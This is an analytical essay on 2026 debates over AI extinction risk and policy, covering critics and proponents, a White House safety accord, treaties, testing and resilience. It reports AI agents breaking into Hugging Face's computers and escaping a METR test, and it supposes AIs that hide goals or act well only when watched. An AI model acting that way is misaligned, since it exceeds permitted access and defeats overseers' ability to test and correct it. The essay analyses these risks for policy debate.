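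Liability is better suited to the dangers Pinker takes seriously than to the extinction risk he rejects. A company that expects to pay for a billion dollars of damage has a reason to prevent it. But a company worth a trillion dollars can't lose more than that in court, however much damage it does, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Liability could still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly, by making companies fix faults that cause smaller accidents first.

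Alexander wants stronger measures. According to Robbins, he favours limits on computing power and sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research fails. His opposition to a ban therefore depends on whether that research succeeds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, adds that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause.

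But Alexander does not want worried researchers to campaign only for individual companies to stop on their own. He wants to keep a fallback he calls plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) as a plan in which the more careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as possible, use the extra time to make it safer, and release it at the last moment. He rejects the plan, objecting that it amounts to racing because you believe you are the good side.

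Alexander's and Pinker's recommendations therefore overlap mainly on ordinary regulation of companies that keep building AI. Both would probably support a law that made a company pay if its AI agents broke into someone else's computers, though for different reasons. Pinker sees such a break-in as the kind of harm that regulation should prevent, while Alexander also sees it as a warning of something worse.

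### Gary Marcus on extinction by 2030

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, also thinks that predictions of doom do harm. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about that particular scenario.

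Marcus thinks many people at the leading companies sincerely believe their technology could kill everyone, and he does not accuse Coxon of lying. He finds it terrifying that they have talked themselves into building it anyway. He quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and says the company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. But Marcus sees less reason to trust such people on subjects outside their technical expertise, such as how wars work.

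Marcus has three objections to the prediction that AI will cause human extinction by 2030. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world, or will be soon. They are not yet superintelligent, though he presumes they eventually will be. And even a superintelligence with a motive would need a way to kill every human. Marcus says he has never seen anyone who predicts doom deal with this last problem in a sophisticated way. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt, but finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing.

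The last objection is the most important, because the first two may only postpone the danger, and it is a fair criticism of the book. But Marcus exaggerates when he suggests that nobody worried about extinction has thought carefully about how AI could cause it, since Critch, Tsimerman and Greenblatt all have. Their work partly supports him, because most of the futures they describe could leave survivors, but it is no reason to stop worrying.

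Marcus's deadline is 2030. Someone could agree that extinction by then is very unlikely and still accept Hubinger's estimate, because most of the 10 per cent risk could come between 2030 and 2036.

Marcus thinks AI is already doing harm and that talk of doom has made matters worse. He writes that whenever someone warns that AI will kill us all, investors give the companies billions more, which concentrates power in a way that is itself highly dangerous. He adds that the safety research "Doomers" have sponsored has not produced a working solution to the core problem.

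Alexander has answered a similar complaint, that companies warn of extinction to raise their share prices. He points out that several of their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, in some cases before the industry existed. This is a good reply to anyone who doubts the leaders' sincerity, but Marcus objects to the effect of the warnings, and even sincere warnings can attract investors. To show that these did, he would need evidence that investors were responding to them and not just to products that many people were paying for.

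### Timothy Gowers and the argument that AI has no wants

The British mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, used to worry much more about climate change than about AI. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which never appeared. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) suspects the reason was that his arguments were too elementary to interest Yudkowsky. His main argument was that an AI can't want to kill us unless it has wants, and it was not at all clear that AI has any.

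Gowers now calls this a "layer-1" argument, one of the first that come to mind. People who have studied the subject have standard replies to such arguments, others have replies to those replies, and so on. He compares his former position to that of climate change deniers who use an argument they could find a rebuttal to in two seconds. A layer-1 argument can be right, but he thinks anyone who relies on one should know the usual reply and be able to answer it.

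The usual reply is that "want" can mean to feel a desire or, in MIRI's sense, to pursue a goal, which requires no feelings. AI may well feel no desires. But the argument works only if AI doesn't pursue goals either, and AI agents that spend hours getting around obstacles clearly do something like that.

Robbins's imaginary Ayn Rand makes the same mistake when she says that a machine "wants nothing" because "it was built to please". A system that reliably finds ways to please people is pursuing a goal in the second sense, and that goal is dangerous if deceiving people is the easiest way to achieve it.

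An AI might also kill people without wanting them dead, even in the second sense, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story of the machine economy. Gowers originally planned to organise his post around their paper.

Part of his old argument still stands as a question about how long an AI keeps a goal. The break-in at Hugging Face is much better evidence that an agent will pursue a goal until its task ends than that it will pursue the same goal for years and hide it from everyone.

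Several events led Gowers to reconsider the risk. Immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. In September he said he was founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed because he did not know how worried he should be, not because he shared Tsimerman's level of concern. He then learned disturbing details of the Hugging Face incident and read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours. He found it better than the reviews had led him to expect.

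He admits that he avoided the subject partly because he feared what it might demand of him. He wondered how he could face his young grandson if he came to believe there was a 30 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within five years and didn't make a great effort to prevent it. Such reluctance is a reason to distrust one's own scepticism, though it doesn't show that the scepticism is mistaken.

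Gowers gives no probability of extinction and says he is far too uncertain to recommend any particular view. He hopes only to persuade some readers to take the problem more seriously. He also does not think mathematicians are the main hope, since Tsimerman himself admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do much more in the short term.

He argues for involving mathematicians anyway because, if they could lower the probability of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save an expected eight million lives. That figure doesn't depend on the size of the risk, but the reduction would be harder to achieve if the risk is small, because mathematicians would have to remove a larger share of it. They would have to remove a two-hundredth of a 20 per cent risk, but more than a quarter of a 0.38 per cent risk, which was the median superforecaster's estimate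 in 2022.

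## How partial agreement enters AI policy

Jacob Coxon's television warning came in a month when claims about extinction reached the top of American politics. On 8 September 2026 Coxon, a 27-year-old who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune.

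Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not accuse them of faking it. Researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

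Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct. In the same post he put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, the estimate that Marcus quotes.

The following weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives as his reasons that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He does not cite a probability of extinction as a reason. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind endorsed his call.

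On Monday 14 September, President Trump called recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance told reporters the same day that Americans should not be scared. He found it odd that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). But he still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would deal with the risks and keep the United States ahead of China (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*, 2026).

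On 29 September Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House to sign a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

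### What each policy assumes

The proposals now in circulation fall roughly into four groups. The table gives the main belief on which each depends.

| Policy | What it would do | Main belief it needs |
|---|---|---|
| International ban | Stop everyone from building superintelligence until it is known to be safe | People probably can't make it safe in time, and inspectors could catch cheats |
| Coordinated slowing | Let companies keep building AI, but more slowly | Extra time would make AI much safer |
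| Transparency and testing | Make developers assess risks, admit outside evaluators and report incidents | Companies may miss or conceal dangers that others would find |
| Resilience | Strengthen society's defences against many kinds of harm | AI will do harm somehow, and the same defences work against several causes |

None of these beliefs includes step 6. Someone who expects people to survive an AI takeover could still support a ban because they think permanent loss of control would be bad enough to justify one.

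### An international ban

In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Governments would monitor smaller training runs and track specialised AI chips. Because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power, the draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI that was safe. The researchers thought the treaty would work if governments adopted it immediately, but conceded that the political will did not exist.

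Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that governments should be ready to destroy an illegal data centre by force. Supporters of a ban therefore have to believe that superintelligence is dangerous, and also that inspectors could find hidden chips and that the danger justifies some risk of war.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a ban and calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

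The worry about authoritarian states is an objection to a ban that only democracies obey. It would be a much weaker objection to MIRI's treaty, which China would have to join, unless China could cheat. Amodei's main disagreement with MIRI is that he believes people can build AI safely, but he offers less support for this than one would expect, and he runs a company that a ban would ruin. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and hardly tries to argue for it.

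Critics who would lose less from a shutdown have also opposed one. Wildeford, who puts the probability of extinction below 5 per cent, warned about the downsides of a shutdown in his review of the book. Vermeer, who led the RAND study, thinks the catastrophe is too uncertain and AI's benefits too valuable to justify one. Christiano doubts that a takeover would kill everyone, but he wants a pause because he thinks a takeover could happen within a year. Wildeford and Christiano both reject the claim that extinction is nearly certain. They disagree about policy largely because they expect different things to happen in the near term, before any extinction.

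The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He justified it in Fortune by saying that the people building the technology admit it "could threaten the future of humanity". Most of the critics in this debate would accept that this is possible.

### Slowing down together

Amodei's alternative to a ban has three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators the same access as its employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help to do this, because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian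 ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

Amodei says he saw little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models at the time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks that today's models show what can go wrong, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

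This is close to Alexander's hope that people will learn enough from weaker AIs to align stronger ones, and both would fail if AIs hid their goals. Slowing down appeals most to people who think alignment is moderately hard, because they expect the work to need the extra time and to benefit from it.

In November, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. People who expect AI to behave like earlier technologies have less reason to want such a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think AI's effects will take decades. But they agreed with the *AI 2027* team that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, which gives them a reason to consider a speed limit, though it does not commit them to Amodei's.

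Other objections concern who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, and he favours regulation. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leading company has an interest in rules that keep its rivals behind. This conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to set the pace, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe.

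### Transparency, testing and resilience

Disclosure and testing rules require the least agreement about the future of AI. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. A legislator who thinks AI cannot cause human extinction could therefore still vote for it.

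Policies that produce better information about AI can attract people who agree on little else. In a joint statement, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team all backed audits and whistleblower protection. Narayanan and Kapoor see better information as a way to find out whether the alarm is justified, while the *AI 2027* team thinks it might provide the last warning before a takeover.

The more of the extinction argument one accepts, the more the limits of testing matter. An evaluator can report that agents broke out of a test, as METR did, but may not notice an AI that behaves well because it knows it is being watched. Disclosure also changes nothing unless someone has the power to act on it. Amodei's November proposal would give legal force to audits and risk assessments, whereas the White House accord leaves enforcement to the companies and refers only vaguely to future laws.

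Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. In *AI as Normal Technology* they warn against restricting powerful AI to a few organisations. They think such restrictions would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power, and would leave society highly vulnerable if one of those organisations failed. Drastic measures against superintelligence could therefore make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Vermeer's advice to reduce nuclear arsenals and improve pandemic surveillance also focuses on resilience.

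Vance made a cruder version of this argument on the *All-In* podcast. He said developers who think they are building Frankenstein's monster should stop, or build defences against it (Times of Oman, *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, 2026). He complained that Anthropic's newest models included a powerful hacking tool that companies desperate to protect themselves could not access.

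His complaint illustrates a conflict between resilience and control. A tool that finds holes in a company's network helps the company close them, but it also helps criminals get in. If Anthropic gives the tool to every defender, some copies will reach attackers, and if it keeps the tool to itself, the holes stay open. People who mainly fear misuse by ordinary criminals may want defenders to have wide access, while people who fear AI agents acting on their own may prefer that fewer agents have the ability.

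In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) also supports resilience, but because he is more afraid of people using AI to hurt one another. He backs international agreements and cooperation between companies to prevent this. He doubts that AI will kill everyone, partly because he expects a highly intelligent AI to value humanity and partly because people would have other powerful AIs on their side. The first reason contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he doesn't refute. But his policy doesn't depend on that reason, since defences against human attackers would be worth having in any case.

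Someone who accepts step 5 has the least reason to rely on resilience. Better vaccines and safer networks would slow an AI of roughly human ability but might not stop one that could find weaknesses faster than people could fix them.

### What a 2.6 per cent chance implies

Take Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of 2.6 per cent, and suppose for simplicity that it covered only extinction. With 8.3 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be:

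0.026 × 8.3 billion ≈ 216 million

This calculation assumes that either everyone dies or nobody does, and the figure of 216 million deaths is the average of those two outcomes, weighted by their probability. It is more than twice the number of people killed in the Second World War.

Some people conclude that the dispute over certainty hardly matters. A passenger who learns that a plane has a 1 in 40 chance of crashing won't board it, and she doesn't need to know whether the true chance is as high as 19 in 20. Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way about even odds of extinction, and Greenblatt does so about the chance that a takeover would kill everyone.

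But the passenger can safely stay at home. A seriously ill patient might sensibly accept an operation with a 2.6 per cent chance of killing him, but would refuse one with a 95 per cent chance unless he was about to die anyway. Amodei sees AI partly this way. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a long ban would also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

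A ban could itself be dangerous. Suppose a treaty would halve the risk of extinction from AI, but enforcing it would add one percentage point to the chance of a nuclear war that killed 5 billion people. That adds 50 million expected deaths, which the table subtracts from the deaths the treaty would prevent. The lowest figure in the table is the median superforecaster's from 2022.

| Chance of extinction without the treaty | Expected deaths prevented | After subtracting the risk of war |
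|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 16 million | −34 million |
| 2.6% | 108 million | +58 million |
| 95% | 3.9 billion | +3.9 billion |

Under these invented assumptions, the treaty is worth having if the risk is above about 1.2 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog and Yudkowsky should therefore both support it, and the median superforecaster should oppose it. Arguing over whether the risk is 3 or 95 per cent would be a distraction, since either figure justifies the treaty.

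The result changes if the treaty reduces the risk by only a tenth, because some countries cheat or refuse to join. It would then prevent about 22 million expected deaths if the risk were 2.6 per cent, fewer than the 50 million it would lead to, but almost 800 million if the risk were 95 per cent. The break-even point rises to about 6 per cent, so whether the treaty is justified depends on whether optimists or pessimists are right about the risk. The claim that certainty doesn't matter is therefore true of policies that impose little burden or work very well, but false of burdensome ones that might fail. Testing requirements impose a small enough burden to be justified at almost any of the published estimates, while MIRI's treaty is justified at 2.6 per cent only if it would work well.

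Counting expected deaths also leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for caution, and the freedoms people would lose under strict surveillance, which would weaken it. And the risk estimates are too unreliable for anyone to know whether the true risk is above or below 6 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting them, and that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to provide one. Coxon and Karpf question the legitimacy of AI companies, arguing that if a handful of companies nobody elected are taking even a small chance with everybody's life, they too owe people a justification. Both complaints are fair, and together they favour policies that make companies reveal what they know, because voters need that information whichever way they decide.

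### Statements that opponents can both sign

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people could develop it safely and controllably. Its early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

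To sign the statement honestly, signatories had to accept that nobody should build superintelligence yet, and accept the conditions for lifting the prohibition. They could disagree about what would go wrong, since the preamble mentioned the loss of jobs, freedom and human control as well as extinction. Someone who thought extinction had a 1 per cent chance could sign because the public had never consented. Signatories could also disagree about how to enforce the prohibition. MIRI's treaty includes limits on computing power and rules for inspectors, but the statement includes neither. It also leaves unclear how scientists could reach a consensus that superintelligence was safe without experimenting on something close to it.

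A wide coalition of this kind is good evidence that many people would like AI development to stop short of superintelligence, but not that they would support any particular treaty, because the hard choices arise in settling its terms. Bannon and Hinton, for example, might well disagree about whether to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

An even stranger coalition formed in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*), the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included safety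 researchers, accelerationists (who want AI to develop as fast as possible) and Steven Pinker.

These people could agree, for different reasons, that Anthropic's conduct did not match its words. A safety researcher may think the company's warnings are right and its conduct is reckless, while an accelerationist may think the conduct is fine and the warnings are harmful. Pinker could object to a reputation for safety that rests on fears he doesn't share. If Anthropic stopped racing, the researcher would be pleased and the accelerationist appalled. We can therefore learn a lot from the statement about Anthropic's reputation, but very little about the probability of extinction or what the signatories want Anthropic to do.

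The joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team had only a few signatories, but it is more useful to a legislator because it names specific measures. A government can pass a law on whistleblowers without first deciding when superintelligence will arrive.

Agreeing to study the problem requires even less, so Gowers could join Tsimerman's advisory panel while unsure how worried to be. Uncertainty like his is a good reason to support research but a much weaker reason to sign a demand for a ban.

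### Whether alarm helps regulation

In September, within three weeks of Coxon's posts, a senator promised a bill, the heads of the largest AI companies asked to slow down, and a president who had called the concern a hoax presided over an agreement on safety. These events seem at first to show that alarm prompts action.

Public opinion also moved. A Blue Rose Research poll dated 9 September, with about 2,300 responses, found that 64 per cent of respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Franzen quotes the Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal, who described the results as "a year's worth of changing attitudes about AI in one week". Blue Rose is aligned with the Democrats, and a technology think tank had criticised it in March for asking leading questions in an earlier survey on AI. "Threaten" is also a weak word, since a danger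 can threaten humanity's survival even if it has only a small chance of causing extinction.

OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their models' break-ins over the summer, and those incidents could instead explain the alarm. Basu describes the White House accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures, and Amodei says the Hugging Face break-in was one of two things that changed his mind. Coxon's posts may have spread so widely because the incidents had already made them believable. Nobody can say how much would have happened if he had resigned quietly or written the same posts a year earlier.

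Support for restrictions was already high before the incidents. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, published a survey of 2,000 American adults with its 2025 statement. About 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it.

Vance's remarks on AI count against the idea that extreme claims always discredit more modest ones. According to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), he dismissed the fear that AI would become "Skynet", the fictional military computer in the *Terminator* films, but also warned that the most powerful models already posed significant risks to computer security. Those who think alarm does harm can still point to this reaction in Washington, because a claim that AI will kill everyone is easy to ridicule, and ridicule can spread to more modest claims.

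The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the damage is subtler. He argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its engineers as men of such genius that their creations might destroy the world. He thinks that arguing over whether the probability of this is 1 or 10 per cent concedes too much, because it accepts the engineers as authorities on the risk. Ball is right to question their authority, but the demand for rules in September came partly from people who distrusted the companies, including one who had just left them, so the industry did not fully control the debate.

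Pinker and Marcus also consider talk of doom counterproductive, and Marcus thinks it attracts investors. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its share sale gives them some support. Basu reports that it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. However, a company has to disclose risks to investors whether or not doing so attracts them.

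This evidence concerns alarm in general, and very little of it concerns claims that extinction is certain. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is compatible with a large chance that everyone will be fine. Sanders spoke of what could happen, and Amodei wrote about botnets. The strongest public reaction so far therefore followed claims that most critics of Yudkowsky and Soares could accept at least as possibilities. Campaigners don't seem to need to claim near-certainty to get attention. Avoiding such claims did not protect them from ridicule, though, since Trump called the whole thing a hoax.

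In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI that opponents often called a response to science fiction. He then sought advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. The group's 2025 report recommended transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and SB 53, a California law passed later that year, explicitly drew on it. So a group co-led by a prominent opponent of the earlier, more alarming bill influenced the later law. But SB 53 also required much less of companies. For instance, it dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and Anthropic endorsed it. A milder bill might have passed whatever its supporters had said about extinction.

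The link between Amodei's essay and the White House accord is less certain. He asked for outside evaluators about two weeks before the accord promised them, and his company signed it, so he may well have influenced it. But similar proposals had been circulating for years, and six companies with different interests had to accept the text. He has also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents, which fits the third step of his plan, though the two governments may have had their own reasons for it.

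Congress had passed nothing comparable. In mid-September, PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) reported that members of Congress had not yet agreed on meaningful safeguards. Sanders's promised ban and Amodei's proposed speed limit would both need their votes, and a legislator who believed Hubinger's estimate could reasonably choose either.
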